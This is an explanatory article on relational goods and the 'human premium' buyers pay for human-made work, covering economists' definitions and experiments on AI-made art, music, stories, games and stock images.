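# Relational goods and services: which work resists automation because a human is part of the value

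## What are relational goods and services?

A relational good or service is one whose value to the buyer depends partly on a human having made or provided it. The usual examples are care, teaching, tailored advice, live performance and hospitality. The category interests economists who study automation because people might still be paid to do such work even after machines could match the result. Economists disagree about how much work belongs in the category, partly because they count different things.

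A substitution test can show whether a product is relational. Suppose a machine delivered the same haircut, diagnosis or exam mark as a person would. If the buyer would not pay less for it, the person was only a means of production. If the buyer would pay less, the product is relational, and the difference is the human premium, the extra amount a buyer would pay for a human provider when the result is the same.

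The premium is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for the human version of something and the most they would pay for an equally good machine version. Economists call each amount the buyer's willingness to pay. If someone would pay up to $90 for a portrait by a painter and up to $70 for an equally good one by a machine, the premium is $20, whatever the portraits' actual prices. The best measurements put real money at stake, because people answering a survey can say they value human work without having to pay for it.

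A child may work harder for a tutor than for a program because a person is watching, and so get better exam marks. A parent who pays extra for those marks is paying for a better result. The human premium is only what the parent would still pay extra if the program taught just as well. The test also assumes that the buyer knows whether a person or a machine did the work. Someone who can't tell a machine's song from a person's, and isn't told which is which, can't act on a preference between them.

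The premium will vary among buyers and can be negative. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, gives the example of passengers who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver.

### Four reasons why work stays human

A product is relational when buyers want a person to do the work. People also do a great deal of paid work because no machine can do it, because a machine would cost more than a worker, or because the law requires a person. These reasons alone don't make a product relational.

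*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) distinguishes between whether machines are technically able to replace labour and whether they cost less. Labour is perfectly substitutable if, for any amount of human work used in production, some quantity of extra machines would yield at least as much output without it. Labour becomes economically redundant only when the machines that replace a worker also cost less than the worker needs to subsist. If machines can do everything but cost more than that, people still hold jobs because they are cheaper.

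If the cost of the machines halves every two years, that stretch would last 2 × log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years, where *c*ₘ is the cost of replacing one unit of labour and *c*₀ is the cost of subsistence. For a machine that costs $1 billion and subsistence of $1,000, Korinek and Juelfs get about 40 years. This is a strong assumption, because it applies the rate of progress seen in computer chips to every machine that replaces a human, including robots. But if it holds even roughly, a millionfold cost advantage protects workers for only a few decades.

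Legal protection differs from preference because it takes the choice away from the buyer. Where the law reserves a decision for a human judge, a defendant can't choose a machine, even if they would be content with one. Moral beliefs can protect human work through either preference or law. A person who believes a human ought to do some job may pay more for a human to do it, in which case the belief acts like any other preference. If enough people share the belief, they may instead persuade a legislature to forbid the machine, and the ban then also applies to buyers who never held the belief.

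Several of these protections can apply to the same job. In the case of a hospital nurse, robots may not yet have the dexterity to turn a frail patient safely, and one that did might cost more than the nurse. The law may also require a licensed professional, and the patient may want a person at the bedside. The nurse's employment today does not show which of these protects the job. The protections will also end at different times. Engineering can remove the dexterity and cost barriers, a legislature can repeal the licensing requirement, and the demand for a person lasts as long as patients feel that way and somebody will pay for it.

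### Where the terms come from

The phrase "relational goods" predates the current debate about AI. According to the economist Luigino Bruni in *Relational Goods*, four scholars introduced it almost simultaneously: the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati in 1986, the economist Benedetto Gui in 1987, and Carole Uhlaner, who studies political participation, in 1989.

Nussbaum's chapter on Aristotle and relational goods in *The Fragility of Goodness* covers friendship and membership of a political community. *Friendship and Tragedy*, a review essay in First Things, summarizes her argument about friendship. Friends are useful because they give advice and help us to know ourselves, but Nussbaum holds that a life without them would be seriously incomplete whatever else it contained. The relationship is therefore good in itself, as part of the good life, as well as for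 anything it helps a person to get.

Uhlaner (1989), in *“Relational Goods” and Participation*, sought to explain why rational people vote or demonstrate when one more person hardly ever changes the outcome. Uhlaner added goods that depend on interaction with other people to citizens' payoffs, and the resulting models predicted more participation than the standard ones. *Relational Goods and Resolving the Paradox of Political Participation* (Uhlaner, 2014) gives a simpler example. Anyone can enjoy a sunset alone, but the additional enjoyment of watching it with someone else is a relational good.

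Gui's account is the closest to paid services. He proposed treating any meeting between people, such as a doctor and a patient or a seller and a customer, as an "encounter" that produces both an ordinary output, such as the treatment or the sale, and an intangible one that arises from the interaction. He called the intangible output the relational good. Bruni reads both Gui and Uhlaner as holding that friendship includes a relational good but is not one itself. On that reading, Nussbaum alone would equate the good with the relationship. Uhlaner objects and calls friendship a prime example of a relational good.

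The terms economists now use for paid work came later, mostly from people thinking about very capable machines. Korinek and Juelfs write of "nostalgic jobs", in which employers hire humans merely because they are human, even though machines could do the work more cheaply and effectively. They suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as candidates. They doubt there will be many such jobs, because three conditions would have to hold. People must be able to tell a human from a machine, which could be difficult because a robot priest might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. People must still prefer the human even when the machine has an equal or better record. And they must have enough income, from wages or capital, to pay for that preference.

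The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "preference limits" for tasks that people would rather have a person do, for reasons of aesthetics, achievement or empathy. He distinguishes these from "moral limits", where people believe that a human ought to do the task. Trammell calls goods that by their nature require human labour "human-intrinsic". In the Forethought essay's example, putting on a concert partly means employing human performers, even once robots can play just as well or reproduce human imperfections for audiences who like them.

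The broadest of the recent labels is the "relational sector", which the economist Alex Imas uses in *What will be scarce?* for "human-intensive, provenance-rich, sometimes artisanal" businesses whose customers pay partly for a person's involvement. Its workers include teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers, clergy, guides, personal chefs, tailors, craft brewers, live performers and many kinds of hospitality workers. Imas also distinguishes between technical and intrinsic obstacles to automation. A sector may resist automation because machines cannot do the work well enough, or because its value depends on not being automated.

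### Where the definitions disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can buy a relational good. In Bruni's account, a relational good satisfies a need but is not a commodity. It has no market price because the people involved must value the relationship for its own sake. Pelloni (2016), in *Relational goods and happiness data*, concludes that markets cannot exchange such goods, the state cannot produce them, and national income statistics leave them out. Imas's relational sector, by contrast, consists of things with prices, and its size is a share of spending. By Bruni's definition, a $40 piano lesson is an ordinary service, although a friendship might develop during it. Bruni allows that people may create a relational good during a transaction, as when a call from home interrupts a business meeting and the participants start talking about their children.

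The shared name can mislead. Research on relational goods in the older sense finds that friends and family matter a great deal to people's happiness, but that doesn't imply the same people would pay extra for a human waiter.

A related difference is that in 1989 Uhlaner excluded goods from exchanges in which anyone could anonymously supply one side. Much paid human service looks like that. For example, a hotel guest may want a person at the desk but not mind who it is. Uhlaner later took a looser position, under which strangers in a theatre can share a relational good if they recognise one another as alike in some way, and how much recognition is enough depends on each person's experience. The substitution test doesn't require recognition, and it counts a premium for any person the same as a premium for a particular person.

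Recent authors, who all have paid work in mind, disagree about which occupations are relational. Imas includes nurses and teachers because their attention, warmth or presence is part of what people value. Trammell groups nursing and teaching with haircuts, as services whose labour requirement has been hard to reduce, and argues that human labour has lasted mainly because human minds and hands are better than anything else available. Both could be right about the same nurse, since patients may value the nurse's warmth while the hospital pays for work that nothing else available can do as well.

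The size of the category depends heavily on the definition. The broad group of services Imas considers, including education, care and hospitality, employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. Trammell's Forethought essay uses arts, entertainment and recreation as its yardstick for human-intrinsic work. Americans spend 1.1% of GDP on these, and a little over half of that goes to wages. Neither figure comes from applying the substitution test. Imas's figure includes people who have their jobs because machines can't yet do the work, cost too much or aren't legally allowed to do it, so it is better read as an upper bound on relational employment in those services. Trammell's figure leaves out relational work in other sectors, such as that of nurses whose patients would pay more for a person.

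### Choosing between a person and a machine

A preference for humans saves a job only if it is larger than the difference in price between human and machine. Let *V* be what the result is worth to the buyer, and let *h* be the human premium, the extra value the buyer places on having a person do the work. The buyer's gain is *V* + *h* minus the human's price when buying from the person, and *V* minus the machine's price when buying from the machine. Since *V* appears in both, the buyer picks the human when *h* exceeds the price difference.

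Suppose, for illustration, that a lesson costs $40 from a human teacher and $5 from an equally effective machine. A learner who would pay a premium of up to $15 for a human teacher likes the human better but still chooses the machine, because the human costs $35 more. A learner who would pay a premium of up to $40 stays with the human teacher.

The teacher could respond by cutting the price. Korinek and Juelfs point out that the cost of doing a job by machine caps the wage people can earn for it. A human premium raises that cap by the amount of the premium, so the learner with the $15 premium would come back for any price under $20, though a teacher may not be able to live on that.

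Cheaper machines widen the price gap only until the machine lesson is free. The gap is then $40, the full price of the teacher, and can grow further only if the teacher's price goes up. Improvements in the machine's teaching can keep raising the premium needed to keep a learner with the teacher. Suppose the program improves until it teaches more than the teacher does, and the learner values the improvement at $10. The premium must then exceed $45, so the learner with a premium of $40 leaves the teacher too.

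Most markets contain buyers of both sorts, so displacement, workers' loss of jobs or tasks to machines, will often be partial. Suppose 100 learners each buy one lesson a week from a human teacher, and 30 of them have premiums above $35. Once the machine is available, the other 70 switch to it, and teachers' weekly income falls from $4,000 to $1,200.

The effect on the labour share is harder to guess. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and it can move separately from wages. If an economy's income triples while its total pay doubles, workers earn more but their share falls by a third. In the market for lessons, teachers now receive $1,200 a week and the machine's owners $350, so teachers still get 77% of the spending after losing 70% of the work. Learners have $2,450 a week left over that they used to spend on teachers,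 and the labour share in the whole economy depends on what they buy with it.

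## Why would a buyer care whether a person did the work?

Buyers can have several reasons for paying more for human work, and some would last longer than others. A machine that makes every bowl different might satisfy a collector who pays extra for a handmade bowl because it is unique, but it would not satisfy one who pays extra because a potter spent a week on it.

Susskind asks what people would still do if machines could perform every economically useful task more productively than they can. He describes three kinds of limits that might leave people with work: general equilibrium, preference and moral limits.

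General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, not from how buyers feel about people. Comparative advantage is the principle that an economy produces most when each worker or machine does the task at which it gives up least of anything else. Suppose an hour of machine time yields 100 reports or 10 meals, and an hour of a person's time yields one report or one meal. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means ten fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer. As long as machine time is limited, it makes sense for the person to cook. But if machine time costs $1 an hour, a machine can cook a meal for ten cents, so a person who cooks one meal an hour can't earn more than ten cents an hour. Susskind accepts that comparative advantage may leave people with tasks that don't pay enough to live on.

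Preference limits and moral limits both arise because people value how work is done as well as its result. But Susskind doubts that many people would insist on a human no matter what they had to give up. Economists call such a preference lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where no later letter can make up for an earlier one. A patient with a lexicographic preference for human doctors would choose one who missed half of all cancers over a machine that missed none. Few people are like that, so for almost every buyer, a large enough improvement in the machine would outweigh the preference for a human.

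In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment with a market for games, buyers preferred the AI's games even when the experimenters made it very clear that no human had helped to make them.

### Beauty and achievement

Susskind's first example of an aesthetic reason for preferring a person is the Sistine Chapel, where visitors admire both the ceiling and the fact that a person painted it. People may buy hand-brewed coffee and hand-tailored suits for the same reason.

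Researchers test this by showing people identical works and changing only what they say about the maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that paintings labeled as AI-made got lower ratings for beauty, profundity and worth. An AI label lowered ratings even among people who said they couldn't tell the works apart. It also reduced awe and perceived creativity, especially for people who believe that only humans can be creative.

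Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes five experiments by Ponce de Leon and White with visual art and poetry. Works labeled as AI-made inspired less awe, and in turn less empathy, than the same works labeled as human-made. The researchers attribute this to people looking less hard for meaning in something they think a machine made.

People don't always pay less for work they rate lower. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story with a human or an AI label. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but not what they would pay to finish it. Low ratings might also reflect dislike of AI more than admiration for people. Both would favour the human today, but the dislike could fade as people get used to AI.

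Susskind also considers that people may come to prefer machine art. In 1979 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program would have to wander the world and live through joy, loneliness and grief before it could write music as the great composers did. Susskind imagines future listeners who admire a machine's music because it draws on all human experience rather than one composer's life. They would then prefer the machine's work out of the same awe that now leads people to prefer human work.

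Achievement reasons come from the pleasure of watching people test human limits. Susskind's main evidence is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional chess had a future and put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. Machines then became so strong that it is unclear whether a human partner adds anything. Chess between people survived, and at the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that the game was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship.

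Chess is better evidence than a survey, because people have known for decades that machines play better and still watch humans play. Further progress in machines is unlikely to weaken this reason, since spectators judge players against other people. But the reason applies to little ordinary work. Few clients care how their accountant ranks against other accountants as long as the tax return is right. Even where it applies, it may support few jobs, because a few star players can entertain millions of spectators.

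*Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) suggests that when an artist uses a personalized AI system, people give the artist more credit for the images but don't find them more beautiful. An artist who works with AI might therefore keep some of the premium that comes from achievement but still lose the part that comes from beauty.

### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Susskind divides empathy into a cognitive side, understanding what another person feels, and an affective side, feeling it with them. Some machines already beat people at parts of cognitive empathy, such as telling a genuine smile from a polite one. Susskind sees no progress on affective empathy and expects none until machines are in some sense conscious.

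He also warns that people overestimate how much work needs empathy of either kind. Many customers who once dealt with friendly cashiers, personal accountants and human financial advisers now use automated checkouts, tax software and automated investment services. They wanted the shopping, the tax return and the investments, and human contact was only the usual way of getting them. The same applies to doctors who insist on the personal touch because it helps them diagnose accurately, since a machine may reach the diagnosis without it.

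Buyers have a stronger reason to care whether a person did the work when they want someone to share in what they feel. Susskind gives the example of someone at the end of life who wants help to die well and also wants their suffering to be understood. He suggests that the same may be true of a parishioner talking to a member of the clergy, or a patient talking to a psychologist.

Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. A patient who values a nurse's sympathy is relying on a belief about the nurse, who may feel very little at the end of a long shift. If patients came to believe that a machine felt for them, they would have less reason to pay for a nurse, whether or not the belief was true. If everybody believed the machine felt nothing, its being conscious would not change their reasons to pay for a nurse. An experiment could test the effect of such beliefs by giving people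 the same comforting words and varying only whether they think a person or a machine wrote them.

### Having what others can't

Imas puts more weight on exclusivity. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) propose that people want something more when others want it and can't have it. Let *v* be what an object is worth to a buyer for its own sake, and *w* the most it is worth to anyone who can't get it. If *w* is larger than *v*, the buyer will pay *v* + *α*(*w* − *v*), where *α* measures how much the buyer enjoys having something others want and can't have. Otherwise, the buyer will pay only *v*. With *α* at 0.5, someone who values a print at $4 would pay $7 for it on learning that an excluded person valued it at $10.

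They tested the idea in four experiments with real money. In the laboratory, 118 people could use part of the $15 they had earned to buy a T-shirt made for the experiment. Each person wrote down the most they would pay. Anyone whose figure was above a randomly drawn price bought the shirt at that price, so no one had a reason to understate. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median figure was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not.

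Imas's statement that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" is based on this result. The result probably overstates the usual effect, because the experimenter excluded people in front of the group. Imas and Madarász acknowledge that this may have made the motive look stronger. In an anonymous online experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The median rose from $4 to $6 when only 60 of them, chosen at random, would get the chance to buy. Imas also describes this as nearly doubling, but it is a 50% increase.

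The remaining experiments better show why offers rose. In one, 274 people bid in auctions that each had a single T-shirt for sale, so exclusion could not be a sign that shirts were running out. Barring people at random raised bids by about 78 cents on average, compared with an average bid of $1.41 across the whole experiment. Barring the people who had said they wanted the shirt least had no consistent effect. In another experiment, with 446 people recruited online, some participants learned that the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. Those participants offered 68 cents more, on a base of $3.67, when three others might miss out than when only one might. Participants who learned that the others wanted it less did not raise their offers. Both results are consistent with people liking to have what others want.

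Not everyone has this taste. When the others wanted the print as much or more, 51% of people offered more as the number at risk of exclusion rose, 29% didn't change their offer and 20% offered less.

None of this involved a choice between a human and a machine. Imas makes that link with a later experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on physical art prints with different descriptions of AI's role in making them. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. If both prints were worth $10 as part of a large edition, a single copy would be worth $14.40 if human-made and $12.10 if AI-made, so exclusivity alone would give the human-made print a $2.30 premium. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing AI work as endlessly reproducible, however many copies supposedly exist. He doesn't report how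 many people took part, so it is hard to know how precise the percentages are.

AI-made work still gains from exclusivity on these figures, and sellers can create exclusivity without much human work. Imas and Madarász note that limited-edition sneakers can sell at markups of 800–1,000% over similar versions. If makers of AI products could convincingly promise never to produce another copy, the gap between 44% and 21% might shrink.

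Imas extends the argument from art to teachers, nurses and therapists, but the experiments offer little support for this. A parent may well want a better teacher than other children have, but it is less obvious that they would value the same teacher more because other children had none. The premium also depends on some people being excluded. It could keep some people employed serving those who can pay for exclusive access, but it is a poor reason to expect that everyone who wants a human carer will have one.

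### Uniqueness and the maker's touch

In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2020) argue that buyers look for uniqueness when a purchase expresses something about their beliefs or personality, and that they associate uniqueness with human labour. A tattoo in memory of a parent is symbolic in this sense, unlike a replacement drainpipe.

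Across six studies, people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly for products with higher symbolic value. The difference varied with how much people generally wanted to be unique. In a mediation analysis, a measure of how much they wanted uniqueness from the purchase also statistically accounted for the effect of symbolic value. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that changing people's desire for uniqueness would change whether they chose human or robotic labour.

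This reason doesn't apply to functional purchases, where Puntoni says buyers don't particularly value uniqueness and may even dislike it. Most people replacing a drainpipe, for example, want one exactly like the last. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, Puntoni expects the preference for human labour in symbolic purchases to last and perhaps to grow as machines do more. It seems plausible that the desire to be unique will last, but it is less certain that people will keep associating uniqueness with human labour, because software can already give every customer a different design. A customer who learns this may still want a unique tattoo but no longer think that only a person can provide one.

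Buyers would still have other reasons to value the maker after that discovery. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people found handmade works more attractive than machine-made ones because they believed the handmade works contained the artisan's love. This held after the researchers accounted for perceived uniqueness, effort, quality and expense. People also pay more for works that were physically closer to their creator, and for copies with low serial numbers, which are closer in time to the moment of creation. Varying the designs a machine produces does not give buyers that sort of contact with a person.

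Like the empathy reason, this one depends on what buyers believe about the maker's feelings, so it would weaken if people thought a machine could love. It may also weaken when makers use AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* reports that using AI in creative work reduces the love and authenticity audiences perceive in it, so a craftsperson who uses AI to keep prices down could lose some of the premium buyers pay for their work.

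### Status from other people's time

In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen used the phrase "conspicuous consumption" for spending that displays a person's social standing. Goods that everyone can afford don't display it. If machines make most goods cheap, people who want to show their rank will need something that remains scarce, and human time is an obvious candidate. For example, a dinner that took a cook all day would impress guests in a way that an identical machine-made dinner could not.

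Some scholars imagine a world in which everybody owns a machine that produces anything for free. Shoes and cars would then confer no status, but everyone would still have only 24 hours in a day. People would compete for other people's time and offer their own in exchange. On this view, some paid work would survive even if production were completely automated. Demand for it would persist as everyone got richer, because status depends on rank and people could never all have enough of it.

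Status and exclusivity are different motives, though they are easy to confuse. Imas and Madarász compare a diamond ring with a fake that onlookers couldn't tell apart from it. A buyer who cares only about impressing others should choose the fake and save money. A buyer who enjoys having what others want but can't have will choose the diamond, since few people long for a fake. Researchers could separate the two motives in human services by checking whether the premium for human work falls when nobody else will know who did it.

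Status would do little to protect workers if other scarce things displayed it just as well. The supply of Van Gogh paintings and of houses on any stretch of coast is fixed, and neither needs much labour. Imas concedes that land, energy and computing power may absorb much income, and Trammell, in a reply to the essay, points out that people keep inventing new things to spend money on. Signs of human work are also easy to copy. The British shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers embroidered initials on shirts that aren't handmade, so customers can buy some of the look of handwork without paying for the labour.

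### Moral reasons and accountability

Someone may believe a person ought to sentence a defendant or pull the trigger of a weapon even if a machine would make better decisions. Susskind describes several reasons for this view. Followers of Kant may hold that humans have a capacity for moral judgment that a machine could only imitate. Others think only a human can bear responsibility for the outcome. The philosopher John Tasioulas writes of a solidarity between the judge and the person being judged, because both are rational beings.

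Better machines threaten these beliefs only to the extent that the beliefs depend on results. Doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often end up appealing to instinct or experience, and a machine might one day give clearer reasons than they can. That would weaken the common argument that a human should decide because a human can explain the decision. Susskind considers the view that a person must decide regardless of the outcome more secure, though he expects its supporters to find it harder to hold as the outcomes of human decisions fall further behind those of machines.

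Accountability can also matter to a customer who has no moral objection to machines. A client may want a financial adviser who could lose a licence or a reputation over bad advice. This adds to the human premium only if the client would pay extra for that accountability even if a machine's advice were just as good.

How well that premium would last depends on what clients want after a mistake. If they want their money back, the company running the machine or an insurer could compensate them. If they want somebody to face them, apologize and perhaps lose a career, compensation won't be enough. An experiment could offer clients a human and a machine with the same error rate and the same guarantee of compensation, and test whether they would still pay more for a human who could be held to account.

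## Do people pay more for art, music and writing made by people?

People usually rate a creative work lower when they think AI made it, but it is less clear that they also pay less for it. Several experiments with money find no difference, while the largest one on music finds a difference mainly among pop listeners.

### Stories, games and pictures

Abel and Johnson gave 654 American participants the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants knew this, while the rest thought Brown had written it. Partway through, the researchers stopped everyone and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. As in Imas and Madarász's T-shirt experiment, a randomly drawn price then determined who could read on.

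The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The average offer fell by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, the average time people would work by less than three seconds, and reading time by about 2%. These last three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Afterwards, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of this group thought human writing was more meaningful, and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet within this group, people who thought a machine had written the story offered about as much as people who thought Brown had written it.

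The experiment is stronger evidence against a large premium than against a small one. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, the fall in ratings would reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, which is probably too little to detect in a sample of this size. Participants had also read half the story before they made their offers, so the result may not hold for people deciding whether to start a story by an AI.

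In *Creative destruction*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann set up a market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some people designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others on its own. Buyers named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of a basic one. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Buyers also offered less for games by creative professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's.

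The researchers tested for a human premium by telling only some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Buyers who weren't told valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than people's, and buyers who were told valued them 6.0 cents more. The estimated human premium is therefore 0.8 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the reported figures imply a margin of error of about six cents either way, so a premium of a few cents on a 37-cent game is still possible. The researchers also told some buyers that their payment would go to the human designer, which made no difference.

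All the human designers used AI to write the code, so the experiment tested whether buyers would pay for human ideas. Buyers might feel differently about a game that a person had programmed by hand.

In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker planned laboratory auctions of pictures for 240 people. They used an online survey to find pictures that people couldn't reliably identify as human-made or AI-made, so that any difference in bids would more likely reflect what bidders knew about the maker than how the pictures looked. The title of the resulting 2025 paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, reports that consumers were indifferent between the two.

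The three researchers then designed a larger online version with Timo Heinrich. They registered the plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the month before they published a Hamburg University of Technology working paper, *A Silver Lining?* (2026). Each person has £12 and bids against three others for ten items, one at a time. Some people bid on small art prints and others on mugs printed with haiku. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. One randomly chosen round counts for real.

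Each person sees only human-made items or only AI-made ones, and knows which. The plan called for 252 people in each of the four groups, enough for a good chance of detecting a gap of about 58 pence. Before the auctions, the team predicted that people would bid less for AI work on both products.

### Music

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran three studies with German-speaking participants. The first, a survey of 2,000 people in two waves (2018 and 2021), found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. In 2024 they played electronic dance music to 425 people and varied whether listeners knew that AI had generated it. Knowing this did not lower listeners' opinion of the music, with or without vocals.

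The third study, also from 2024, involved 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. The researchers varied whether a song was made by a person or an AI, and whether listeners were told which. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay the same for either kind. Learning that a song was AI-generated made people less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. The researchers write in ProMarket that most of this effect came from pop listeners.

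People may listen differently when they think a piece has no human composer. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes work by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who found that listeners imagined fewer stories as a piece unfolded when it was attributed to AI, even if a person had composed it. But the effect of a label isn't consistent, even within pop. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* covers a study of new pop music that found no bias against AI-generated music.

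### Why the results differ

The type of music may be part of the explanation. Fans of electronic dance music are used to music made with machines, while pop fans may care more about the singer's life and personality. The AI label did no harm to dance tracks with vocals, so a human-sounding voice doesn't seem to be enough to make listeners care whether a person made the music.

People may also care more about whether a human made something when they compare human and AI work side by side. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people rated art on a scale in one experiment, and 102 people chose between two options in another. The choices showed a preference for human art that did not show up reliably in the ratings. But a forced choice doesn't measure how strong a preference is, because someone who would pay a penny more for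 the human picture makes the same choice as someone who would pay £50 more. In the games market, many buyers saw both kinds of game, but there was no clear premium for the human-made ones.

Neither the story nor the games gave buyers anything to keep. Someone who buys a print may look at it for years and tell visitors who made it, so they have more reason to care whether a person did. The print experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel fits this explanation, because being the only copy added more to the value of human-made prints than to the value of AI-made ones. The laboratory picture auctions don't fit it, because bidders could keep the pictures but were indifferent to whether a person had made them. It may also matter whether other people know about the purchase. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants made their offers in private, whereas some people might pay extra for human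 writing to show others what they value.

Expensive sales of AI art are also hard to interpret, because they don't show whether collectors would have paid more for the same pictures made by hand. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art in early 2025 for more than $700,000, beating its estimates. Christie's presented the works as evidence of "human agency in the age of AI", so some buyers may have been paying for the work of the artist who used the AI.

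### What happened when AI entered a marketplace

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest websites for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license for commercial use. The site began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022 but banned AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. This let the researchers compare searches for things like "tennis ball" with searches for brands like Starbucks. Their data covered 1,841 search terms and more than three million images.

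The arrival of AI images raised the number of active sellers by 88%, the number of new images by 78% and total sales by 39%. Sellers working without AI left at a rate of about 23%. Production of images without AI fell by about 800 a month, and their sales fell substantially.

Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs them the same, so AI sellers did not win these sales by charging less. At equal prices, a buyer willing to pay even slightly more for human work would choose it over an equally good AI image. Sellers had to label AI images, and buyers could filter searches by whether an image was AI-generated. Many still chose AI images, and Goldberg and Lam think this is probably because the quality of new images rose. They estimate the rise at about 2%, using a model trained on earlier sales to predict how likely each image was to sell. The variety of images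 also rose, by 28–35% depending on the measure.

Fixed prices also meant that sellers couldn't charge more for images made by people. The site pays sellers 33% of what a buyer pays for each image, or about $1 on a plan that costs $30 for ten images. A photographer who travelled to a location and hired a model gets the same amount as someone who typed a prompt. The large number of new images also made any one picture less likely to sell.

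Human sellers fared better in some subjects than in others. Production shifted almost entirely to AI in small niche markets, but human and AI sellers both stayed in business in pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam connect this with the legal release that the site requires from anyone whose likeness appears, which can be harder to get for an AI image. That protection comes from law, so the survival of human photographers there is not good evidence that buyers prefer them.

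Buyers of stock images may be especially unlikely to pay more for work made by a person. A journalist who needs a picture of someone filling up a car wants it to suit the article and has little reason to care who took it. People choosing a picture for their own home might care more about who made it.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) warns that a flood of plausible but mediocre work also makes it harder for buyers to find good creators. If this problem were severe, buyers would give up and total sales would fall. Total sales on the stock-image site rose, so the problem had not yet driven buyers away.

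Human musicians face a similar problem on streaming services. According to ProMarket, these services collected $20.4 billion in 2024, or 69% of the world's recorded-music revenue. They paid about 70% of that $20.4 billion to artists and their labels, in proportion to their share of streams. A million songs with one stream each therefore earn as much as one song with a million streams, so AI producers can take income from musicians without having a hit. A subscriber's preference for human music helps musicians only if it changes what the subscriber plays.

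Sales figures alone rarely show why buyers prefer one product to another. Fortune (2026) gives two possible explanations for why apps built with AI are unpopular. Their makers may be less experienced and produce worse apps, or customers may value scarcity and a human contribution. Only the second explanation would mean there is a human premium.

### How can buyers tell?

A seller can earn a premium for human work only from buyers who believe a person made it. Suppose buyers would pay $12 for an illustration by a person and $10 for an equally good one by a machine, but can't tell them apart. If half of all illustrations are AI-made, a buyer who goes by the odds will pay $11 for any of them. Human illustrators lose $1 of their $2 premium on each picture, and AI sellers gain $1. If nine in ten are AI-made, the price falls to $10.20. A trusted label saying that a person made the picture would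 then be worth $1.80 per picture to a human illustrator, and just as much to an AI seller who used it falsely.

People find it hard to tell whether a picture was made by a person. In the online test that *Beauty Is Human* analyses, 11,123 people made this judgement about 50 pictures. Their median score was 60%, while random guessing would give about 50%. People were also more likely to think their favourite picture was human-made. They thought so 77% of the time, compared with 55% for everyone else judging the same pictures.

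Even among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people had an AI-made favourite that they thought a person had made. The AI works that people like most may therefore earn the human premium without their sellers having to lie about who made them.

Labels could mark AI work, human work or both. MIT Sloan describes earlier research by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague in which people favoured content they knew was human-made but weren't averse to content they knew was AI-generated. If buyers behave that way, human makers would gain most from labels on human work. If buyers behave like the pop listeners, who wanted a song less after learning it was AI-generated, labels on AI work would also help.

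As of 2026, music companies mostly ask the people who upload songs to declare their use of AI. The AI Musicpreneur (2026), an industry newsletter, reports that Apple Music introduced tags for this in March. In May, the distributor DistroKid added an AI disclosure option to its upload page, and Spotify expanded its test of AI credits. The streaming service Deezer instead looks for AI music automatically and flags about 75,000 tracks a day.

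In a survey quoted in Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure*, 73% of respondents supported disclosure when a service recommends AI-generated tracks, and 40% said they would skip AI songs entirely. The story experiment gives reason to doubt that all of the 40% would actually skip them.

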